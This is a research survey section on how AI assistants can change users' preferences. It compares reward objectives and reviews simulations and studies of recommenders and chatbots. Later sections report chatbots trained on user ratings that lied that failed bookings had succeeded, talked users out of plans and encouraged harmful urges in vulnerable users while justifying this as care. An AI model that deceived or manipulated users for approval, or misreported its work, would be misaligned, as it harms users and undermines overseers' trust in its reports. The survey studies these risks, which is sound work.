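Changing how far ahead an assistant plans does not settle which preferences it should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her later one. The choice is harder if the assistant caused the change, for example by soothing her health worries until they no longer bothered her.

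Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each based on a different answer to this question. The table applies them to the previous section's holiday example. As before, there is a 0.6 chance that the user wants quiet, the right plan earns 10, asking a question loses 1, and sending the message that makes her want quiet loses 0.5. The last column shows her average payoff, judged by her original taste.

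| Objective | What counts | What the program does | Worth by her starting taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, by the preferences she holds then | Sends the message, books the cottage | 5.5 |
| Final reward | Every moment, by the preferences she holds at the end | Sends the message, books the cottage | 5.5 |
| Myopic reward | The present step only, by her present preferences | Books the cottage at once | 6 |
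| Initial reward | Every moment, by the preferences she held at the start | Asks, then books | 9 |
| Natural-shift reward | Each moment, by the preferences she would hold by then if the program had done nothing | Asks, then books | 9 |
| Privileged reward | Every moment, by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct (here, quiet) | Books the cottage at once | 6 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The same as real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the development of her preferences unchanged | Asks, then books | 9 |
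| ParetoUD | Whether a policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences she could come to hold | Does not send the message | – |

Under real-time reward, the message scored 9.5 and the question 9. Initial reward lowers the message's score to 5.5 and leaves the question at 9, so the program no longer has an incentive to steer her. Natural-shift reward gives the same result if her taste would have stayed the same without the program. Constrained real-time reward still gives the message 9.5 but rules it out because it raises the probability that she wants quiet from 0.6 to 1, which leaves asking as the best policy.

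### Objectives that leave room for steering

The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment seems the best judge of it. But this objective gave the holiday program an incentive to send the message, and it made turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist the best policy over three or more steps.

Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight. It leaves even more room for influence because it counts only the person's last outlook. Suppose a system has only one step with Bob. If it does nothing, he keeps his original outlook and scores that step at 10. If it shows him a conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores the step at 100. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. A response can earn a better rating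 by flattering the rater or hiding information.

Myopic reward is attractive because a system that ignores the future cannot plan to profit from changed preferences. But it still encourages clickbait, which brings extra clicks immediately and loses trust only later. It also makes an assistant less useful. The holiday program, for example, never asks its question, because asking subtracts 1 from its reward immediately and the better booking comes a step later.

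### Objectives that follow one set of preferences

The argument for initial reward is that an assistant seems to have no reason to change later preferences if they don't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues answer this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He does nothing to become one, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lived as a poet, he would be averse to that life.

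Under initial reward, the best policy is to push Derek into poetry and keep him there, because his original ambition still determines the score. That life changes his preferences, and each step of it is worth −10 by his new ones, but initial reward gives them no weight. The assistant therefore gains nothing from changing his preferences, even though its best policy does change them.

In a smaller case, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant optimizing his initial reward makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, as he first wanted, but he still falls one unit short of his new target, and the added anxiety lowers his own score from −1 to −5.

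Initial reward can also hold a person to preferences she no longer has. Suppose the holiday program learned years ago that its user wanted quiet, and she has since come to want company for reasons of her own. The program still counts a week in the cottage as worth 10, though it is now worth nothing to her. If she cancels every cottage it books, the program can score 9.5 by first sending the message that makes her want quiet again. Initial reward now creates the incentive to steer her that it removed at the start.

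Asking her again each year might not solve this because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a person who is already locked in may restate the same preference. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, a reward based on those initial preferences favours keeping him one. If he later returned to his original outlook by chance, the best policy under that reward would be to make him a conspiracy theorist again.

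Natural-shift reward deals with part of this problem. If the woman would have come to want company anyway, the program scores her later holidays by that wish. However, the objective ignores any improvement the program makes possible. Suppose the program suggests a sailing course and she comes to love sailing. It would still score her sailing holidays by the tastes she would have had without the course.

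Natural-shift reward doesn't help Derek either, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. Both it and initial reward fail in the clickbait example because they keep scoring each item as a user who still trusted the feed would. The best policy under either is therefore to serve clickbait every time.

With privileged reward, the designer decides which preferences are correct. One well-known candidate is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The approach works if the designer chooses well, but nobody can observe such idealised preferences. A designer who decides that quiet is good for people will build a program that books the cottage for everyone. Even when the preferences are well chosen, the person may lose them when the assistant satisfies them, as Derek does.

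### Objectives that permit almost nothing

Constrained real-time reward rules out influence directly and then lets the assistant serve whatever preferences the person has. The constraint covers all influence, including harmless side effects. If the program's question led even one user in a hundred to change her mind, the constraint would bar the question. The program would then have to book the cottage without asking, which yields an average of 6. If a week in a cottage made people fonder of solitude, the constraint would bar that booking too.

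ParetoUD allows some influence. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the UD in the name) if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to hold. Among those policies, the assistant must choose one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the rest. For example, suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but in either case would consider both careers better than staying stuck. The assistant may therefore encourage either one.

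Now suppose the holiday program knows that its user wants company, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| What the program does | By a wish for company | By a wish for quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Books the resort | 10 | 0 |
| Books the cottage | 0 | 10 |
| Sends the message, books the cottage | −0.5 | 9.5 |

ParetoUD rules out the message because, judged by her current taste, it leaves her worse off than having no program. But it permits both the cottage and the resort, and Carroll and colleagues leave open how to choose between efficient policies. If every booking carried a fee that lowered its score by 1, the resort would score −1 judged by a wish for quiet, and ParetoUD would rule it out. The program would then have to do nothing, because of a preference she would acquire only if the program gave it to her.

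Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective for Bob, Derek, Charlie, the clickbait feed and a personal trainer discussed below, and judged whether each policy was acceptable. The table below counts their verdicts. It leaves out privileged reward, whose results depend on which preferences the designer picks.

| Objective | Policies judged undesirable, out of five | Examples where the system just keeps to its default |
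|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 1 | 2 |
| Final | 2 | 2 |
| Myopic | 3 | 2 |
| Initial | 2 | 2 |
| Natural-shift | 2 | 2 |
| Constrained real-time | 0 | 5 |
| ParetoUD | 0 | 4 |

The two objectives with no undesirable policies avoid them mostly by leaving things as they are. The exception is Charlie's case, where ParetoUD permits the assistant to frighten him into drinking more, and Carroll and colleagues could not say whether that was acceptable. Five invented examples cannot show how often each failure would occur in practice, but one bad case shows that an objective does not guarantee against undesirable policies.

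### Scoring actions as if they changed no preferences

A designer can also try to remove the incentive for influence without deciding which self is right. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from what they call *delicate state*. This is any part of the world that is easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to write a reward, such as someone's political beliefs. Their method scores an action by all its effects except those that pass through the delicate state:

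score(a) = E[U if the assistant takes a, with the delicate state as it would be under a default action]

In the holiday example, the delicate state is the user's taste. The program predicts how her taste would develop under the default, then scores each plan as if her taste followed that prediction. The message scores 5.5 and asking scores 9, the same as under initial reward. In the causal diagram, the method deletes the arrows from the program's actions to her taste, so there is no control incentive on her taste.

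The prediction requires a baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three.

| Baseline | How the designer predicts her taste | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Simulates what would happen under a trusted default policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State | Applies a rule for how such tastes usually develop | The natural drift is well understood |
| Fixed | Assumes her taste stays as it is now | Little change is likely |

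Several earlier proposals fit this scheme. Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual learner uses a policy baseline, and the recommender rewarded according to a model of the user's original opinions uses a fixed baseline.

In a small test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but the short route is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective and a fixed baseline takes the long route, because it scores the short route as if the person were still on the path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short route. It can respond to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to cause them. A holiday program built this way would book the resort for a woman who had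 come to want company, whereas a program using initial reward would keep sending her to the cottage.

A path-specific objective does not rule out side effects. For example, the photographs that help a user choose a cottage also make her fonder of solitude. Constrained real-time reward would bar the photographs, but a path-specific objective would allow them because they are useful even if her taste stays the same. Allowing such side effects is safe only if the delicate state, here her taste, is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

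Farquhar and colleagues showed why this matters in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Ordinary training gradually encouraged the more predictable users to visit more often and made their tastes even more predictable. All three baselines reduced the drift in tastes with little loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. Some drift continued because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes.

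The method also requires the designer to draw a correct causal diagram, observe something as hidden as a person's taste, and decide which parts of that person's mind count as delicate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot determine the quantity the method needs, so the designer must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Derek's problem remains if the baseline predicts that he will keep his ambition.

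### Penalising departures from natural change

A penalty discourages influence without banning it. The designer predicts how a person's preferences would develop without the assistant, measures how far the assistant shifts them from that prediction, and reduces the reward by λ times that distance. Some of the same researchers proposed such penalties for recommender systems in 2022.

In the holiday example, the message raises the probability that the user wants quiet by 0.4. With real-time reward and this penalty, sending the message scores 9.5 − 0.4λ and asking scores 9, so the program asks when λ exceeds 1.25.

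The penalty must last as long as the influence does. Over the ten yearly holidays in the previous section, asking every year scored 90 and one message with a permanent effect scored 99.5. If her taste would otherwise have a 0.6 chance of being quiet each year, a single penalty of 0.4λ prevents the message only if λ is above about 24. If the penalty applies every year, it totals 4λ, and a λ of about 2.4 is enough.

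Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty also discourages side effects, but it treats good and bad changes in preferences alike. If a user learns from the program that the resort has a quiet wing and changes her mind, the program is still penalized. A wrong forecast can even lead the program to lock in old preferences. Suppose she is forecast to keep wanting quiet, but a new friendship makes her want company. The program can then reduce its penalty by persuading her to want quiet again.

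### Preserving the person's options

The previous section applied *empowerment* to the assistant's actions, but a designer can protect the person by measuring it for her actions instead. Her empowerment is the *channel capacity* between her actions and their results. If she can choose any of four bookings and reliably get it, her empowerment is 2 bits. A cottage booking that she can't cancel reduces it to 0. An assistant that preserves her empowerment would therefore prefer bookings she can cancel, even without knowing what she likes.

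*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea to assistants that complete text, including computer code. Predictable text gives the writer little empowerment, so the assistant learns to write it for her. The training method selects the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. The writer can then concentrate on less predictable decisions, such as how to design a program.

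This approach needs a model of what she can do and a list of which outcomes count as different, but no forecast of how her preferences would develop. Like information gain, it ignores how much the outcomes matter to her. A choice among eight nearly identical cottages would give her 3 bits of empowerment, and a choice between a cottage and a resort only 1 bit. A program rewarded only for keeping her options open would also never favor her committing to a holiday.

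Empowerment is a weak defence against steering. It is measured as a channel capacity, which depends on what she could choose, however unlikely she is to choose it. After the message has made her want quiet, she can still book any of the four places, so her empowerment is still 2 bits.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity doesn't account for people's limited rationality or whether they attain their goals, and proposes an objective meant to account for both. A measure that included only the options she would realistically consider might count the message as a loss. But the designer would then need a detailed model of her mind, which empowerment had seemed to make unnecessary.

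Protecting one person's options can also reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that helps its user can disempower bystanders. For example, a holiday-booking program might reserve the last rooms at several resorts while its user decides, leaving other travellers with nowhere to stay. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* therefore combines measures of many people's power, using methods from collective choice theory.

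### Which changes are legitimate

None of these restraints separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and scores alone may not contain enough information to do it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. They give this example the same scores as Bob's, so an objective that depends only on scores must approve both changes or reject both. Anyone who accepts nudging Diana but objects to converting Bob must be relying on something other than the scores.

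*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and others were worried about bias. Kanwal and Tran, however, point out that societies shape some preferences on purpose. For example, schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

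Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges a change by how it came about, mainly by how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. If a woman suspects that she is missing something and takes several sociable holidays to find out, a taste she acquires for them is legitimate by this test. It would not be legitimate if a program had produced it by sending her messages on her loneliest evenings. A recommender that gradually interests her in resorts falls in between, since she never set out to change but could have stopped watching.

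Influence can affect a person's wish to stop as well as their ability to do so. A program could leave its off switch in plain view and still make a person unlikely to use it. People also sometimes choose a change that is hard to reverse, such as a strict treatment programme, because they expect to want to leave halfway through. Ammann offers her test as a starting point, and it would need further conditions to handle either case.

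The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a more basic problem in *Transformative Choice*. Becoming a parent often changes what a person cares about, and she cannot know beforehand what it will be like. She may now prefer to remain childless, even though she would favor having the child once she was a parent. Paul concludes that the ordinary theory of rational choice gives her no basis for deciding.

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, replies that the user can treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves and decide for them all by taking a weighted average of what they value. In the holiday example, let w be the weight on her original taste and 1 − w the weight on her taste during the holiday. The message scores 9.5 − 4w, and asking scores 9. The program asks whenever w is above 0.125, so even a modest weight on her original taste protects her here.

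The theory does not specify the weights, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that the weights can be separated from the preferences. For example, Bob's low score for conspiracy theories may already reflect how little he cares about the satisfaction of a future conspiracy theorist. They also warn that someone who chooses new weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. Averaging also assumes that the scores of different selves are on a common scale.

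Paul and Pettigrew also disagree about when one party may nudge another. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person nudged judges afterwards that she is better off. The holiday message passes this test because everyone who reads it ends up wanting the cottage she gets. Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may approve of the manipulation, so he looks for approval both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends this stricter test to long sequences of actions.

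The stricter test protects Bob, but it also seems to let a tired Diana veto a nudge she would soon be glad of. Pettigrew answers this by asking for her overall judgement, which gives some weight to what she values at other times. A tired Diana might agree, on reflection, that the trainer should nudge her. But then someone has to find out what she thinks on reflection, and her complaints when she is tired are poor evidence of that.

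Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for an assistant that helps someone over a long period. People build their preferences from values and reasons, and they revise them as they learn, reflect or adapt to what is available. An assistant can aim for what someone would want if she were better informed when she is only finding out what she already likes, but not when her values change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the assistant follow standards for its role, which the people affected by it should negotiate and agree on.

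They accept that an ordinary reward can work for narrow tasks such as travel planning. Their objection would apply to a program that planned the same woman's holidays for twenty years. People already think a good travel agent may suggest somewhere new and describe it honestly, but should not play on a client's loneliness. A standard like this could allow the news about the quiet wing and forbid the message, even if both changed her taste by the same amount.

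However, people in the same role often disagree about these cases. One good trainer would push Diana and another would leave her alone, so the designer still has to choose between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that it is better to negotiate this choice openly than to hide it in a reward function. But the company that sells the assistant may have more say in that negotiation than the people who use it, and its interests may differ from theirs.

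Kanwal and Tran propose governing the whole course of a person's preferences. They want it to stay coherent, rest on good information, be protected from manipulation, be open to the person's endorsement, and leave her with more power when the future is uncertain. These conditions can conflict. For example, a woman who reflects carefully may decide to give up coherent tastes for unsettled ones, and a designer would then have to decide which condition to relax.

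Designers face a version of this problem whenever someone's answers change between sessions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests different remedies for different causes. If a person has thought more carefully about a moral question, the designer could give her later answers more weight. If her answers vary at random, a training method that tolerates noise would suit better. To choose between the two, the designer needs to know why her answers changed, so an assistant that may have influenced her should record what it showed her and when.

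## Testing a trained assistant for these pressures

An evaluator usually can't read the objective off a trained assistant, because training produces behaviour rather than a formula. But the evaluator can start with a record of what the assistant showed someone and when, watch what it asks and does, measure what people want with and without the assistant, and change one part of the set-up at a time.

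### Signs an evaluator can measure

An assistant trained with an information bonus will probably ask questions whose answers don't change any of its decisions. To find these questions, the evaluator saves the conversation just before the user replies, then continues it several times with a different reply each time. If the holiday program makes the same booking whichever luggage colour its user names, her answer had no value for that booking. The answer might still matter for a later task or when combined with another answer, so the evaluator should also vary several replies together and test the program on later tasks in the same conversation.

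A reward for long conversations could also produce idle questions. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists excessive follow-up questions among the manipulative patterns found in chatbots. To tell which reward caused the questions, the evaluator can put the user's favourite colour in the user's profile beforehand. A program rewarded for information gain would then earn nothing by asking for it, but a program rewarded for long conversations still would.

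A riggable learner has a reason to avoid a question when the likely answer would give it a goal that is hard to satisfy. Suppose the user's earlier messages make it 90% likely that she would say "company", and asking subtracts 0.5 from the reward. In an assistance game, the program assigns 90% probability to that wish. The riggable program can also predict her answer, but it treats the two wishes as equally likely until she answers.

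| Worth of a satisfied wish | Design | Score if it asks | Best score without asking | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 2, quiet 10 | Assistance game | 2.3 | 1.8 | Asks |
| Company 2, quiet 10 | Riggable learner | 2.3 | 5 | Books the cottage |
| Company 10, quiet 2 | Assistance game | 8.7 | 9 | Books the resort |
| Company 10, quiet 2 | Riggable learner | 8.7 | 5 | Asks |

The riggable program asks only when it expects a high-value answer, and the assistance-game program does the reverse. The evaluator can also have a copy of the program predict her answer. If the copy predicts "company" and the program then books the cottage, the program is not acting on its own prediction.

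To detect influence, the evaluator needs a comparison group that plans holidays without the program. Suppose 60% of people in both groups want quiet at the start. A month later, 90% of the program's users want it, compared with 62% of the others. The program accounts for about 28 points of the 30-point rise among its users, and the entropy of their tastes has fallen from 0.97 bits to 0.47. But comparing these totals would not show that the program had made people's tastes less stable if as many people switched from quiet to company as switched the other way. The evaluator should therefore also ask each person the same question twice, a few days apart, and compare how often people in each group repeat their answer.

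Confidence is also worth measuring, because a person can become less sure of a preference without abandoning it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) asked people for their opinion on a topic and their confidence in it before and after they discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbots varied in how sycophantic they were, meaning how inclined they were to agree and flatter. Someone other than the assistant should ask these questions, because the assistant's wording alone could change the answers.

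Stable preferences are not always a good sign, because optimizing for initial reward can lock them in. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking because its user endorsed them at the start, though he would otherwise have come to question them. A before-and-after measurement would show no change, so detecting the chatbot's influence would require a comparison with people who had no chatbot.

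### Telling an incentive from a side effect

An assistant can change what people want without gaining from the change, as when photographs that help a user choose a cottage also make her fonder of solitude. It can also stand to gain from such a change but fail to learn how to cause it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. Observing whether users' tastes change is therefore not enough to establish whether an incentive is present.

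Experiments can narrow this down by varying what the assistant has to gain. The table shows what the holiday program would do under its best policy, using the penalties from the earlier examples.

| Objective | Her tastes can't change | The program can change her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Asks about quiet or company, then books | Sends the message, then books the cottage |
| Initial reward | Asks about quiet or company, then books | Asks about quiet or company, then books |
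| Real-time reward plus 1.5 per bit from answers | Also asks about luggage once | Keeps unsettling her favourite colour and asking again |

If the assistant sends the message under real-time reward but not under initial reward, the objective is probably responsible. If it also stops sending the message when messages can't affect her taste, a general tendency to send photographs is a poor explanation. In a simulation, the evaluator can hold θ constant. With real people, the evaluator can instead ensure that the assistant never earns reward from the changes it causes.

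The horizon is the third thing to vary. Since some influence pays only over short or middling horizons, the evaluator should compare several.

Krueger and colleagues showed how easily a designer can be wrong about an agent's horizon. In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earned 0.5 more immediately but lost 1 at the next step. They set the agent to count only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected, and with ordinary training it usually did. They then trained many agents side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, although nobody had changed the reward or told them to plan ahead. Copying the agents with the best results had favoured those that increased their own later rewards.

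Q-learning, another standard method, produced agents that cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without that selection step. The agents usually made the same move twice in a row, so they confused the effect of their present move with that of the previous one. An evaluator should therefore test how the trained assistant behaves rather than rely on the horizon written in its code.

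### The evidence from recommender systems

Russell claimed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that click-maximising feeds make people more predictable. In the same passage, which *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes, he added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. His claim about feeds concerns a pursued incentive, so evidence that feeds affect people would not be enough to support it.

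Krueger and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated news service. The simulation was built so that seeing an article always made a user more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Interests therefore drifted under every system. The experiment compared ordinary training with the method that copied the best performers, in 20 pairs of runs with matching random seeds. Copying the best performers made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. It caused this extra drift only in systems that were more than 60% accurate. In less accurate systems, it caused less drift than ordinary training, so a test on a weak system could have missed the problem.

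They also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner inherits its changes. This brought the cooperating agents close to ordinary levels but did not work in the news service. An evaluator who used swapping to remove the incentive would need to check that it had worked.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) varied how far ahead a recommender system planned. Their simulated users had tastes arranged around a circle and chose less randomly in two regions, which made users there easier to engage. All users started outside these regions. A system that planned ahead drove most of them towards one spot. A system that considered only the next step pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. Under random recommendations,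 the baseline for natural shifts, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way.

The table gives average total engagement, with the same recommendations scored by three sets of tastes.

| System | Tastes users had at the time | Tastes they started with | Tastes they would have had under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
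| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by about 30%, but the recommendations became worthless when judged by users' original tastes. The users and content were the same, so the difference came from how far ahead the system planned. However, Carroll and colleagues built the high-engagement regions into the simulation and chose the set-up so that a system would act on its incentive to change users' tastes. They warn that systems won't act on such incentives in every real setting. The result shows that ordinary training can find the strategy Russell described when it exists, but not how often it exists.

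A company cannot observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also used a trained model to estimate them from users' choices. For the unpenalised planning system, the three estimated scores added up to 8.91, while the true total was 6.33. The estimated total was still lower than the penalised system's. In this simulation, an evaluator using the estimates would have picked the safer system but underestimated the harm done by the other.

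Field studies since then have had mixed results, partly because they measure what people consume and not what they want. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that findings on diversity often conflict. Recommenders can lead each person to explore more while concentrating total demand on fewer items. Other studies reviewed in the paper found that people's listening became less varied over time, or that news recommendations increased polarisation under some conditions.

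The largest recent experiment suggests that better recommendations do not simply narrow what people watch. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the original recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements increased viewing and people's reliance on recommendations. They also shifted viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones.

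This does not refute Russell, because a population's viewing can become more diverse while each person's becomes narrower. Someone who used to watch hits of every kind might settle into moderately popular crime dramas, which would make total viewing look more diverse. Both groups also had a recommender, so the experiment has no baseline without one. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, explain the results with a model in which tastes stay fixed and the system gets better at finding them. The data fit that explanation, but the researchers did not measure tastes separately. An earlier model of Netflix viewing, in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), estimated that random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity.

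Simulations built to contain Russell's mechanism therefore support it, but these field studies neither confirm it nor rule it out. A better test would give some users a system that planned further ahead, keep the content the same, and later measure how predictably each person chose from a neutral list.

### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbots learned harmful ways of earning approval. They found similar results with models of up to 27 billion parameters.

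In one setting, Williams and colleagues trained a travel-booking assistant whose booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to make the user doubt the trip, for example by asking whether she was sure about New York in such weather. That question weakens a wish the assistant can't satisfy, though it looks like a request for her preference. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but talked users out of travelling.

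In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge. Even when only 2% of them would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and respond properly to the rest. Williams and colleagues revealed this difference by testing the same model with simulated users who differed only in character traits. A model trained this way showed nothing unusual on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

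An average over all users could hide such targeting. If an assistant changed a preference in half of a vulnerable 2% of users, the share of all users with that preference would move by one percentage point. If half the population held the preference to begin with, a simple comparison would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Testing matched pairs of simulated users is cheaper, provided the evaluator can guess which traits matter.

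The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide to their objectives. In it, they usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although training had rewarded only approval. Longer horizons of up to ten steps did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps. But training over the longer horizons was unstable, so the lack of a significant increase may be due to the training method rather than a weak incentive.

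All the raters in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call one of the four settings unrealistic. But OpenAI later withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering, and *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, takes this as a sign that sycophancy is not a rare failure. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also describes an experiment with real people, in which Sabour and colleagues found that chatbots with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions on which tactics to use. The experimenters gave the chatbots these objectives, so the result shows that chatbots can influence people but doesn't show that ordinary training would lead them to do so.

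### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The study used language models to judge a conversation's *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether it could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. It also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret over a message that Claude had written.

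| Kind of disempowerment | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements not the user's own | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions against the user's values | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculated that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

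Value judgements are the closest of the three to the preferences in an assistance game, and the study found no confirmed harm there. But the method could detect such harm only if the user recognised it within the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted may not regret the change. Sharma and colleagues also note that the classifiers make mistakes and that the figures may not apply to other assistants.

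They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs also rated above average, but those in which users had acted against their values rated well below average. Users therefore seem to rate conversations lower when they notice the harm and higher when they don't. Training an assistant only on these ratings could give it an incentive to cause harm that users don't notice. But the ratings can't show how the same people would have rated a different reply, and some people may like to defer.

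The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may have contributed, but changes in who left ratings or in how openly people discussed their problems may have too.

The most direct evidence about incentives comes from a test of *preference models*, which predict human judgements and supply the reward in training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model to pick the best reply from increasingly large sets. If the model scored disempowering replies higher, their share of the picks should have risen as the sets grew, but it barely changed.

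That preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so raw user ratings may create a stronger pressure than it does. It did not reliably discourage disempowerment either. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy. The test also scored single replies, so it could not detect influence whose benefit appears only later in a conversation.

### Experiments that measure changed preferences

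Randomised experiments can show whether assistants change what people want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. Among the 944 people in the analysis, 70.1% of those who had spent five minutes with the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had first preferred.

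In a second experiment, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned the type of topic at random. Before and after the experiment, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human, both or neither to discuss personal issues with.

| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
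| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The flat result for non-personal topics suggests that neither the passing of a month nor daily use alone caused the shift. But the study had no group without an AI, and not all of the 2,539 people who enrolled stayed, so those who did may not be typical. The study also relied on what people said they would choose, not on whom they later confided in.

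Their underlying preferences may not have changed. People in the five-minute experiments found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so they may have learned something about it without changing what they value. No one varied ChatGPT's objective, so the shift is not evidence that ChatGPT had an incentive to cause it. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer an AI afterwards. Requests for personal information did not predict a change, so the results don't support the worry that such questions draw people in by themselves. Both findings are only correlations.

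Other trials measured opinions, intentions or well-being. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict. They also cite two randomised trials from that year, led by Kirk and by Luettgau, that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained use. Those null results concern whether assistants help people, so people's preferences may still have changed.

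### What the findings can say about assistance games

Developers mostly train current assistants on large amounts of text, then adjust them with human ratings, preference models and examples written to match a specification, rather than by solving assistance games. This process does not require the assistant to keep a belief about a person's θ or to maximise a reward that depends on it. A chatbot's behaviour, whether flattering or good, therefore neither refutes nor confirms the theorems about assistance games.

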